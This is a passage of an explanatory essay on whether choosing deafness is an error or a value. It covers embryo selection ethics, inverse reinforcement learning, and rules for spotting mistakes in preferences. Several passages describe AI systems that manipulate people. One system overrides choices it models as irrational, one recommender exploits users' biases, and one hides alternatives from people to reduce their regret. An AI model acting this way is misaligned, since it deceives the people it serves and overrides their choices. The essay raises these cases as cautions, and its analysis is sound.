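Some critics worry instead about the public cost, as Tucker did with implants. Wallis answers that no parents can predict what their child will cost or contribute. This isn't fully convincing, because many parents could roughly estimate the cost of an interpreter. But so few families select for deafness that the total expense would be trivial, and we don't usually ask other parents to justify having a child who may need extra help.

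### A right to an open future

Dena Davis, an American bioethicist, argued in 1997 that it is wrong to try to have a deaf child because it restricts the child's future. She drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents shouldn't close off important choices before the child is old enough to make them. Davis thinks a deaf child's body, as well as discrimination, would limit her options. A deaf girl is unlikely to become an orchestral violinist, for example, and can't chat easily with most people she meets.

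Defenders of the choice reply that all parents close off options. A couple who raise their son on a remote sheep farm make him less likely to become a ballet dancer. Sparrow, like Barnes, doubts that more choice is always better. These replies show that parents needn't maximize a child's options, but Davis can accept that. She need only claim that deafness removes too many, and a deaf girl, unlike the farmer's son, can't regain those options by moving to a city at eighteen.

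Some advocates appeal to Deaf gain. Wallis mentions Kitty O'Neill, a deaf stuntwoman who averaged 512.7 miles an hour in a rocket-powered car in 1976 and said that being deaf helped her concentrate. But hearing people can also drive fast cars, and it is hard to name a career that a deaf child of Deaf parents could pursue but her hearing sister could not.

Fahmy's more basic objection is that Beth exists only because of the decision that supposedly narrows her future. Ana's wider future was never available to Beth, so her parents can't have taken it from her. If Beth has a right to an open future, choosing her embryo doesn't violate it. Davis could still say that it is better to have a child with more options, but her argument would then be a version of Savulescu's, with options in place of well-being.

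So it matters how much being unable to hear limits a person's freedom. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who shares Davis's general concern, accepts that in some circumstances it makes only a small difference. A good example is a child with signing parents in Washington, close to Gallaudet and thousands of other signers.

### When it might be permissible

Another objection, made by some philosophers, is that good parents accept the child they get rather than ordering one to suit themselves. Duchesneau and McCullough did well by this standard, since they were ready to welcome a hearing baby. The objection also applies to couples who screen out deaf embryos, and most of the CODAs in the survey were similarly even-handed.

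Wallis concludes that selecting for deafness is sometimes permissible. She relies on Barnes's view that disability is a mere difference. She has in mind a child who grows up with Deaf parents, learns to sign as a first language and lives in a society that accommodates deaf people. She also claims that the main objections assume in some way that deafness is bad, which is the point in dispute.

Some critics do assume it, but others have reasons, such as the options Davis describes. But Wallis doesn't need to prove them wrong. Even if deafness is a small disadvantage for a child in such a family, parents may usually accept small disadvantages for the sake of things they care about. People have children while they are poor, or raise them in a minority religion that will make school harder, and few of us think they have done wrong. A Deaf couple who choose Beth because they want to share their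 language and community with her have the same kind of reason.

It would be harder to defend a deaf couple who don't sign, know no other deaf people and want a deaf child mainly for company. Their child would have most of the disadvantages of deafness and little of what makes up for them. Their wish might be sincere, but they would have good reason not to act on it.

Even if the non-identity argument succeeds, it excuses only the choice of embryo. Once Beth is born, her parents' decisions can make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If they turn down a cochlear implant, or gene therapy if one exists for her kind of deafness, they can't reply that she would never have existed otherwise. They have to justify that decision in terms of her interests, just like parents whose child was born deaf by chance.

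## Can behavior show whether a preference for deafness is an error or a value?

A value learner, an AI system that infers what people value, gets much of its evidence from records of what they did. Suppose the records show that a Deaf man has turned down a cochlear implant nearly every time a clinic offered him one. He may prefer to remain deaf, or he may want to hear but be too frightened of surgery. The system can't determine which is true from more records of the same kind.

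### Planners and rewards

In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out what someone wants from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in two parts, a reward and a planner. The reward is what the person values, written as a number for each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns those values into choices, including every bias, false belief and slip. An observer sees only the behavior that the two parts produce together.

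Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. She still can't work out the person's reward, because for any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior given that reward. They prove this with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behavior whatever the person values. If such planners are allowed, a man who declines every implant might value deafness, hearing or nothing at all.

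Two of the possible pairs matter most in the dispute about deafness, and both fit everything the man does. One is a rational person with unusual values, who declines because he would rather be deaf. The other is a biased person with ordinary values, who would rather hear but refuses because of a bias in his planner. People who hold the cultural view will probably think of the first, and those who hold the deficit view will probably think of the second.

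Researchers already knew that behavior only partly determines what a person's rewards are. For example, doubling all of a person's rewards changes none of their choices, which is harmless because the order of their preferences stays the same. Watching a rational person in enough different settings can resolve some other ambiguities. That doesn't work if the person's rationality is unknown, and the resulting mistakes can be serious. Building on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a system does on someone's behalf, there is some possible reward under which its shortfall from the best option is at least half as large as the worst option's.

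### One refusal, three explanations

The following example is invented, though its formula is a common one in this research. Suppose the chance that a deaf man declines an implant is

1 / (1 + exp(−k(d + b)))

where exp means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The value he places on declining, compared with accepting, is d, which is negative if he would rather have the implant. A bias, b, pushes him toward declining without reflecting anything he values. How reliably his choices follow the total is k. At zero he might as well toss a coin, and if k is negative he tends to pick whichever option scores lower.

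| Explanation | k | d | b | k(d + b) | Chance of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He prefers to decline and chooses fairly reliably | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| He would rather have the implant, but a bias stops him | 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| He would rather have the implant, but tends to pick what he likes less | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

If clinics made him the same offer a thousand times, he would decline about 880 times under any of these explanations. The explanations all give the same probability to any particular record of his choices, so no record can be evidence for one over another.

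Changing the offer helps only if the observer makes a further assumption. Suppose a clinic adds a payment worth one unit to him if he accepts. Under the first two explanations, his chance of declining falls to 0.73. Under the third, he tends to pick what he likes less, so his chance of declining rises to 0.95 if he likes money but falls to 0.73 if he dislikes it. To rule out the third explanation after seeing a fall, the observer has to assume that he likes being paid or that people don't systematically act against their own wishes. Though neither assumption comes from observing his behavior, hardly anyone would object to either.

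The debate is over the first two explanations. If the bias is a fear of surgery, the observer could imagine offering him an implant that needs no surgery. The biased man would decline it only 27% of the time, while the man who prefers to decline would still do so 88% of the time. This test assumes that fear of surgery is a bias, but the man labeled biased may simply mind being cut open. In that case the three units belong in d rather than b, and he made no mistake when he refused the real operation.

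### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this rule would identify the right planner and reward. They measured the simplicity of each planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it.

Three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. In one, the person values nothing and follows a fixed set of instructions. In another, he is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what he does at every moment. In the third, he values doing anything other than what he does, and always fails. A programmer who has a description of the behavior can write any of these pairs by adding only a few lines of code. No other pair can be much shorter, because every pair has to contain enough information to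 reproduce the behavior.

A sensible account is probably longer, since it has to include the size of each bias and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would need details like that for every bias they have. Choosing the shortest program would lead to the conclusion that a person values nothing, or values whatever they happen to do.

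Occam's razor also can't distinguish a sensible account from its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite values and a planner that works against those values. The mirror image is barely longer, because it only adds two minus signs. The third explanation in the table is the mirror image of the first.

The result holds only for programming languages that are reasonable in a sense the two researchers define, because a program's length depends on its language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account was the shortest. The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out how much judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. But defending Occam's razor would require a simple rule for inferring values from behavior, and nobody has found one.

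Another possible solution is to examine how someone decides as well as what they choose. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in the hand. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him and think, from his confidence, that she will lose. An observer who could follow Alice's reasoning step by step might be able to tell which, provided the observer knew what each step was about. A deaf man's explanation of why he declined is similar evidence, and is more informative than a count of his refusals. But an observer who suspects him of making the best of being deaf will discount his explanation too.

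Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a value, and that they cannot get these from behavior alone. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Assuming which mistakes people make

An observer who does make such assumptions can learn a lot. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) assumed that people may hold false beliefs, choose somewhat at random, and give too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone who gives too much weight to immediate rewards takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

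The three researchers applied their model to simulated people looking for lunch on a small map. Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour makes sense if she prefers the cafe and knows she would give in to temptation on the shorter route. In another test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the detour to the cafe once. A model that allowed only for random slips implied that this person preferred doughnuts. With their own model, Evans and colleagues calculated a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54% of the 50 people they asked thought so too.

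The same method could reveal some mistakes about implants. A deaf woman might agree every spring to have the operation in the fall, then cancel every September. On these assumptions, she probably wants the implant and keeps putting off a few hard months. If she refused an operation two years away as firmly as one next week, impatience would be an unlikely explanation.

This success doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Evans and colleagues chose in advance which biases people could have. They also assumed that a person's real preference is the one she would have without a bias toward immediate rewards. Somebody might reply that the woman who cancels every September is finding out what she wants. Evans and colleagues checked their results against ordinary people's judgments because people are good at reading each other in simple, familiar situations, such as wanting a doughnut.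 But few hearing people know what it is like to live as a Deaf signer, so a panel drawn from the public would be a poor check on conclusions about deaf people. Evans and colleagues also called for alternatives to human judgment as a standard.

### When the assumed mistakes are the wrong ones

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared several kinds of irrational behavior and found that assuming the wrong kind reduced an observer's accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proved that even a tiny error in the assumed model of how people choose can produce a large error in the estimate of what they value, though in its experiments the estimates kept improving as the assumptions got closer to the truth.

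Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic. They found that some standard models are robust to certain errors, but that none is robust to even a slight error about how much a person discounts the future. This matters for implants because a deaf adult who gets one accepts surgery and months of practice now in return for whatever hearing comes later. An observer who misjudges the adult's patience could therefore be badly wrong about what the adult wants.

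More reassuringly, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a guarantee for cases where the person is only slightly wrong about their own goal. It also shows that misjudging how randomly someone chooses only rescales the reward. In the implant formula, k = 2 and d = 1 give the same 0.88 as k = 1 and d = 2, and in both cases the man prefers to decline. But those who think he is making a mistake believe d is negative, which would be more than a slight error.

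Other researchers estimate mistakes along with values. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers from people's actions what they tend to overlook, which standard methods can miss. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied language models playing economic games. They estimated each model's preferences together with several kinds of error, such as repeating the previous choice or planning only one step ahead. Behavior can reveal a habit of repetition because the habit depends on earlier choices, but it can't reveal the bias in the implant example, which is the same every time.

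Abels and colleagues also had to fix the overall size of the values, since otherwise they couldn't separate it from how precisely a model chose. They required that precision to be zero or higher, so before looking at any data they had ruled out anyone like the man who picks what he likes less. Values inferred from one game helped to predict choices in the others, while values measured with standard tests often didn't. But predicting choices well isn't enough to identify a value, since all three explanations of the deaf man's refusals predict them equally well.

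Economists have a similar problem when people's choices don't match their answers to questions. Suppose a man declines an implant but names a large sum when asked what it would be worth to him. His preferences may be unstable, or one measure may be noisier than the other. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that the range of results compatible with a single stable preference depends on what researchers assume about the noise.

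One way to avoid such assumptions is to learn from examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind it. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a system this way in *Supervised Reward Inference*, and it learned to infer rewards even from very poor attempts at a task. They could do this because they worked with problems such as robot tasks, where the researchers know the goal. Nobody has a dataset of deaf people's refusals labeled with what each person really valued, and anyone who compiled one would first have to decide whether a preference for deafness is an error or a value.

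Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used an AI judge to identify human judgments that looked biased, and gave those judgments less weight when training another model. They tested this on questions with known answers. In a famous example, most people who read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. When biased answers outnumbered correct ones three to one, models trained the usual way were right less than 2% of the time, compared with 68% for the model trained with the judge's help. The method did almost nothing for kinds of bias the judge couldn't detect.

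Most people can see why the usual answer about Linda is wrong once someone explains it. No answer about implants is wrong in that way, and a judge that classed refusal as a bias would give least weight to the people whose values are in question. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret judgments only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Refusing an implant is not one of those cases. An AI judge would also have its own assumptions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models learn from their training text reasonable ideas about why people choose as they do. Hearing people presumably wrote most of the text about deafness, so a model's ideas on that subject may lean toward the deficit view.

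People also learn what they like over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still learning their own preferences. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, the observer can discover which option the person favors, but not how strongly. A woman who always signs might care a great deal about signing, or might be just as happy speaking. To tell which, the observer needs a stronger assumption about how people choose. Even the weaker assumption is easier to accept for someone who has tried the alternatives.

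### Starting from the Milan vote

A system that can't tell from a deaf person's choices whether their preference is an error or a value might start from what experts believe. Suppose it treats the Milan congress's vote of 160 to 4 for speech over signs as odds of 40 to 1 that the preference is an error. The probability that it is a value is then 1 in 41, or about 2%. The vote is only an example of a large, confident majority. It shouldn't be used for a real estimate, because a campaigner had paid for many of the voters to attend and the question was about signing in schools, not implants.

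Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probability under each. The man refuses with probability 0.88 whether he values declining or a bias stops him from accepting, so the ratio is one, and the odds are still 40 to 1 after a thousand refusals.

The system needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose some deaf adults who declined implants learn everything relevant about the surgery, its likely results, and life with and without it, and the system observes whether each still declines. Suppose also that the preference survives with a probability of 0.9 if it is a value and 0.2 if it is an error. Each adult who still declines then multiplies the odds of "value" by 4.5. The first raises its probability from about 2% to 10%, the second to 34%, and the third to about 70%. If the system had started from even odds instead of the Milan vote,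 the third would have raised it to 99%.

The calculation requires the three observations to be independent. If the adults are friends who discussed the operation at the same Deaf club, their decisions may amount to little more than one observation, and the result stays closer to 10%. The calculation also assumes that the question has one answer for everyone, but one man may decline because he likes his life as it is and another because he believes a false rumor about the operation.

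The system shouldn't be the one to persuade them, either. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertising, which gets people to buy a product and so makes it look as if they wanted it. They also show that a system that models a person as irrational can expect to serve that person's supposed values better by overriding their choices. A system that had already recorded the refusals as errors would therefore have a reason to push people toward the implant, and could then count their consent as evidence that the refusals were errors.

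The result of this calculation depends mostly on the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, which are themselves normative assumptions. Someone who chooses 0.2 assumes that errors usually disappear once people know the facts. That is reasonable for a man who believed the rumor, but less so for the smoker Evans and colleagues describe, who wants to quit, regrets every cigarette, and probably knows the facts already. Oralists often thought of signing as a habit of that kind, which pupils couldn't break. An oralist could have put the probability that an error survives full information at 0.9 instead of 0.2. Both probabilities would then be 0.9, and the three observations would leave the probability of "value" at about 2%.

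The numbers may also need to differ for each preference. Someone who has used both speech and signing in daily life is almost fully informed about the choice between them. But a man deaf from birth cannot gain the experience of hearing from any amount of information, and Deaf parents cannot learn from it what the child they would otherwise have had would be like.

To measure the two probabilities instead of assuming them, a researcher would need a list of preferences already sorted into errors and values. She could then give the people who hold them full information and count how many preferences of each kind remain. But people disagree about the sorting. The Milan delegates would have called a preference for signing an error, while the National Association of the Deaf would have called it a value.

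## How well do rules for spotting mistakes handle these choices?

People already use several rules to sort preferences into errors and values. A father who warns his son that he'll regret a tattoo is using one, and a patient who asks for a second opinion is using another. A value learner could use any of these six rules.

| Rule | A choice is a mistake if |
|---|---|
| Majority | most people with an opinion about such choices think so |
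| Expert | most people trained in the subject think so |
| False belief | the person holds a false belief and would choose differently without it |
| Full information | the person would drop the choice after learning every relevant fact and thinking it over |
| Experience | most people who have lived with both options reject it |
| Regret | the people it affects later wish it had gone the other way |

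Rules similar to each of these appear in writing on value learning or ethics. *Normative assumptions*, a blog post that builds on the planner and reward model, points out that almost everyone considers anchoring, the pull of irrelevant numbers on our judgments, a bias rather than a value. The majority rule relies on this kind of agreement. The post itself proposes the regret rule, under which a system assumes that people's regrets reveal what they value. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, mention assumptions that idealize a person's preferences in ways the person might want, such as removing unconscious fears and prejudices. The full-information rule idealizes preferences by removing ignorance.

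The other three rules draw on the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) discusses the view that someone who expects to be better informed next year should treat their future self as an expert and adopt that self's beliefs now. The expert rule extends this to other people. Harman also imagines a traveler who knows that an expedition will give her misleading evidence that it was worth the trouble. She will be glad she went, but that gives her no reason to go, because her gladness will rest on a false belief. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rely on what mothers tell her, which is the idea behind the experience rule.

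The table below applies the rules to five choices and to the hearing educators' preference for speech, which could equally be the error. Nobody has polled most of the groups involved, so several results are estimates. The majority and expert results for 1900 use opinions from that time. "Varies" means the answer differs from person to person.

| Choice | Majority | Expert | False belief | Full information | Experience | Regret |
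|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deaf pupil signs at school in 1900 | Mistake | Mistake | No mistake | No mistake | No mistake | No mistake |
| Hearing educators exclude signs in 1900 | No mistake | No mistake | Mostly a mistake | Mostly a mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| An adult deaf from birth declines an implant | Mistake | No mistake | Varies | Varies | Divided | No verdict |
| Parents who sign fluently decline an implant for their child | Mistake | Divided | Varies | Varies | No verdict | No verdict |
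| Parents give a deaf child no language she can take in | Depends on the wording | Divided | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |
| A Deaf couple select a deaf embryo | Mistake | Mistake | Varies | Varies | No verdict | No mistake |

### Counting opinions

In 1900 most hearing people with an opinion would probably have called the pupil's signing a mistake and the educators' ban sensible. A poll today might reverse both results, but in either case the pupil understood signs and couldn't follow speech. The majority rule measures what other people think of her choice, and most of them have never had to lip-read a lesson. The same is true for the adult who declines an implant and the couple with the embryos.

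A poll's result can also depend on how the question describes the choice. Many people would approve of parents' decision to concentrate on speech, but hardly anyone would approve of leaving a child without a language. Parents who concentrate on speech do leave their child without a language if the child can't take in speech and nobody signs, though they seldom think of it that way. *An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents* reports that teaching by speech alone is still the dominant approach. According to *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination*, most parents don't give their deaf child full access to a sign language before an implant.

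Harman explains that beliefs all aim at truth, so a better-informed person's belief is a good guide to what you should believe. Preferences have no single aim. A man deaf from birth should probably accept a surgeon's estimate of how much speech he would understand with an implant, but the surgeon doesn't know better than he does what understanding it would be worth to him. Surgeons expect little benefit for adults like him, so refusing the implant passes the expert rule. If he had instead gone deaf last year at sixty, most surgeons would advise him to have the implant, and refusing it would fail the rule.

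How well the rules handle parents' choices depends on which experts the system consults. Howard (2015) notes in *Transforming Others* that medical researchers often judge a cochlear implant by how fluently the child speaks, while deaf advocates ask whether the child has full access to language of any kind. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the same child's implant had succeeded. A guardian in *South African parents' views on oral, signing, and bilingual communication* recalled that doctors "kept pushing us towards cochlear implants", as if deafness were something broken.

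Most geneticists in the countries with published figures wouldn't test a fetus for a deaf couple who want a deaf child, so embryo selection would probably fail the expert rule. But geneticists are trained in how people inherit deafness, which gives them no special knowledge of how good a deaf child's life with signing parents would be. In 1900 the educators were the recognized experts, so the expert rule would have had them judge their own decisions. A panel that included the deaf teachers they were dismissing would have been less sure that those decisions were right.

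### Correcting the facts

The signing pupil relies on her belief that she understands her friends when they sign, which she can test every day. If she also believed she would never need to read English, she would be wrong, but a teacher could correct that belief without stopping her from signing.

The educators' beliefs were much less sound. A teacher who learned that the Milan delegates were wrong about signs and speech would have had little reason to exclude signs. The table entry is "mostly" because critics who simply wanted every American to speak one language would not have changed their position. Their aim was a value, though deaf children would have borne the burden of it.

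Leaving a child without a language is the clearest mistake under both the false-belief and full-information rules. The parents usually expect her to learn to talk, or think that signing will get in the way. If they knew how much harm language deprivation does, nearly all of them would start signing or find someone who could sign with her. Raising her without sign would not count as a mistake if her implant let her take in speech fully, because she would then have a language. A family that wants to sign but can't find a teacher has made no mistake either.

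The other choices vary because people make them for different reasons. One man might turn down an implant because of a false rumor about the operation, and another because he likes his life. Peter and Nita Artinian's change of mind about their daughter's implant is some evidence that their first decision was a mistake under the full-information rule, though their circumstances may have changed as well as their knowledge. Other signing parents might learn everything the Artinians learned and still decline an implant. Likewise, getting to know some CODAs might change one Deaf couple's mind about wanting a deaf embryo but not another's.

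The full-information rule is weak because somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. A counselor could describe employment rates and surgical results accurately and never introduce the parents to a Deaf adult. Gorman and Armstrong warn that programmers may build in assumptions without realizing it, by correcting "obvious errors" or by labeling data in ways that seem obvious but depend on values. A programmer trained by the Milan delegates would have considered signing an obvious error. Removing people's fears is no safer. If a Deaf mother fears that her hearing child will drift away, a programmer might remove the fear as irrational, though it comes largely from her love for the child.

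### Asking people who have lived both ways

For 1900, the rules' results depend on evidence from former oral pupils who took up signing as adults. Judging by that evidence, the ban on signing was a mistake and the pupil's signing was not. A survey that included former pupils who never joined a Deaf club could weaken that conclusion.

The evidence on implants is less clear, since adults who have received them disagree. Nobody can grow up both with and without an implant. Heather Artinian, who got hers at nine, comes close, but she is only one person and had an unusually good start in sign. Parents with one deaf and one hearing child can compare raising them, which tells a couple choosing an embryo something about their own future but not what life is like for either child. By contrast, people who had little language until their teens and then learned to sign have known both conditions, and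 few of them would probably recommend growing up with so little language.

Harman discusses an objection to this kind of testimony. When parents are asked whether having children was a good idea, they may think instead about how glad they are that their own children exist. A mother of a deaf daughter could do the same when another family asks her about implants.

### Gladness and regret

In Harman's example of the problem, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, are deciding whether he should have an implant. They have deaf friends who are glad that nobody made them hear, and they expect Stevie to become a happy deaf man whom they love as he is. They conclude that they will be glad they declined, and therefore that they should decline. This looks like ordinary reasoning. Harman reasons in the same way when she stays home to work on a paper because she knows she'll be glad tomorrow that she did.

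Harman accepts that the parents' later gladness would be reasonable, but denies that it supports their decision. They will be glad because they will love the man Stevie has become, and deafness will have shaped him, but the baby isn't that man yet. A fourteen-year-old who has a child will also love that child and be glad he exists, though she would have done better to wait. Harman thinks some deaf advocates make this mistake when they argue from their own contentment that nobody should give a deaf baby an implant.

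Harman also believes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Howard rejects that belief but still thinks the parents' reasoning is bad, because they consider only one possible future. Stevie and his parents would probably also be glad if he had an implant. Howard wants parents to compare how the child would feel under every option. For implants, this comparison currently doesn't settle the choice, and an adult who declines one may also be content either way. If researchers found that deaf people who grew up signing without an implant often wished they had one, while those with implants rarely minded having them, the parents' refusal would be a mistake under the regret rule.

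Regret is also hard to measure. *Normative assumptions* notes that when someone says how they feel about a gift, it matters whether they are speaking privately or to the relative who gave it. A deaf woman might likewise tell her surgeon that she is delighted with her implant and tell her friends something else. The post suggests asking people which of their regrets are genuine, but warns against using this rule alone, since the result could be a system that just minimizes regret. Such a system could reduce parents' regrets by making sure they never met a family that had chosen differently.

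The rule can fail in the cases where the harm is worst, because a person who grew up without a language may not be able to describe what he missed, or even know that he missed it. The table's "mistake" label relies on people who acquired a language later and can look back on growing up without one.

The regret rule also fails for embryo selection, because of the non-identity problem. A deaf woman who wishes her parents had chosen the other embryo is wishing she had never existed. Few people would wish that, so almost any selection passes the rule, including selection for a painful disease. Passing is therefore very weak evidence that the parents made no mistake.

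### Copying the majority or excusing the minority

A system that relied on majorities or experts in 1900 would have repeated the educators' mistake. Combining the two rules wouldn't have helped much, because the public got its ideas about deaf children largely from the same educators.

Someone who knows this history might overcorrect and treat whatever a minority prefers as a value. The man who believed the rumor would then never hear that it was false. A more serious case is a family from a small immigrant community whose elders say that a deaf child will talk when she is ready. If the system recorded this as a cultural value and gave the family no information about signing, it would be respecting the adults while the child went without a first language.

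It may also be unclear who speaks for the minority. *Cripping AI* (2026) describes heated debates in deaf communities over what counts as a legitimate sign language. A system that always agreed with the leaders of a Deaf organization in the 1940s would have learned to treat the signs that children made up in oral schools with contempt.

Research suggests that language models can portray disabled people's lives too positively as well as too negatively. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, asked three models to write social media posts as disabled people, some of them deaf, and compared the results with 1,250 real posts from disability forums on Reddit. Between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts had a positive tone, while 53% of the real ones were negative. Words such as "journey" and "grateful" were more common in the models' posts, while the real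 writers wrote more about jobs, school and doctors. The real posts may skew negative because people often visit a forum when something has gone wrong, and the figures combine deafness with other conditions, including depression. Still, a value learner that treated the invented posts as evidence would conclude that disabled people are much happier than they sounded in the real posts.

In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) found the opposite tendency. They asked 21 models 234 everyday questions, along with versions of each that mentioned a disability. Depending on the model, the answer to the disability version had a more negative tone in 50% to 62% of pairs. The effect is modest, since nearly half the pairs would go that way by chance. Questions about hearing were among the worst affected. One small model often recommended Braille or screen readers to people who couldn't hear, and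 failed to mention captions or interpreters.

Other studies concern how models judge what people write about disability. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) found that models rated comments as more ableist than disabled people did. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had more favorable results. They showed disabled participants notes on ableism in short stories, one set by GPT-4o and the other by disabled people. Participants agreed with both sets equally but preferred the model's, mainly for its consistency and accessible style, though they found more emotional depth in the human notes. Readers who like a model's explanation of a phrase such as "suffers from" may still not trust it to decide whether a deaf man should want to hear.

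Deaf people also disagree among themselves, so a model can't simply learn the right answer from them. Chakour and Sadat (2025), in *Human-Centered Disability Bias Detection in Large Language Models*, worked with three Quebec organizations to collect terms for deaf and hard of hearing people. "Person with hearing loss" is on both the recommended list and the list of terms to avoid. All these studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and none tested whether a model treats a deaf person's preference as an error.

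### A value is not a permission

Howard retells a story about an old man from the Fratellini family of clowns. The man's father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and the old man blessed his father for it on television. He seems to have meant it, and his father presumably valued the family trade just as sincerely, but hardly anyone would conclude that the father acted permissibly.

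Howard adds that the broken legs left the boy with so few options that even his father couldn't have known whether he was later content or just resigned. Howard doesn't think anyone can dismiss a signing deaf child's contentment so easily. But whatever we think about deafness, the story shows that a parent can have a real value and still be wrong to act on it when a child bears the consequences.

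Even if a system finds that a Deaf couple truly value having a deaf child, it must still determine what they owe the child and whether a clinic should help them. Such questions are much easier for a pupil who signs or an adult who declines an implant, because the person choosing also lives with most of the consequences. Finding an error also doesn't give anyone permission to override the person's choice. The man who believes the rumor is entitled to know the truth about the operation and still refuse it.

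A person can also value a condition in their own life without wanting it for their children. Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret* quotes the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who sees "no inconsistency whatsoever" in being glad of one's own disability while choosing that one's children should not have it. Wallace also suggests that deaf parents who refuse an implant for their deaf child are confused. Some may be, but others could separate how they feel about their own deafness from what is best for their child and still decline the implant, because they can give the child a full language and a community.

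### Keeping several explanations open

A system can use several rules without treating any one result as final. *Normative assumptions* describes such rules as adjustments to the probabilities of different explanations, so a regret or a false belief can make "error" more likely without proving it. When results come from the same people, as with the public and the educators in 1900, the system should count them only once.

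Suppose 100 deaf adults decline an implant, 70 because they like their lives and 30 because they believe a false rumor about the operation. A system that treats every refusal as a reflection of the person's values leaves the 30 misinformed, while one that treats every refusal as an error keeps pressing the 70 to change their minds. Without knowing who is in which group, a system can instead give everyone accurate information about the operation and ask once more. The 30 can then reconsider, and the other 70 lose a few minutes.

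A list of people's mistakes can be dangerous because it can be used to manipulate them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommended videos. When it had data on both what users liked and which tricks worked on them, they finished its videos about 77% of the time, compared with 46% when it chose what they would like best, but they were worse off. If someone wanted a deaf woman to have the operation, a system that had recorded her fear of surgery and her fear of losing her friends would be able to select which fear to work on.

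Whose answers matter depends on the choice. For the adult's choice, it is mainly his own. For decisions about children, a system would need to hear from deaf people who grew up signing, people who grew up with implants (including those who stopped using them), deaf adults who prefer speech, and parents who chose each way. For decisions about embryos, it would also need to hear from CODAs. It should not make any of them pick one of the two views of deafness. In *Perspectives of Global Deaf and Hard-of-hearing Community Members on Sign Language Technologies* (2025), 60% of deaf participants regarded deafness as both a cultural identity and a disability, and 35% as a cultural identity alone. A survey about sign language technology mostly attracts people who care about signing, so these figures are weak evidence about other deaf people. People who grew up without a full language are the hardest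 to reach, because they can't fill in a questionnaire and may need a Deaf interpreter who can work with gestures and drawings.
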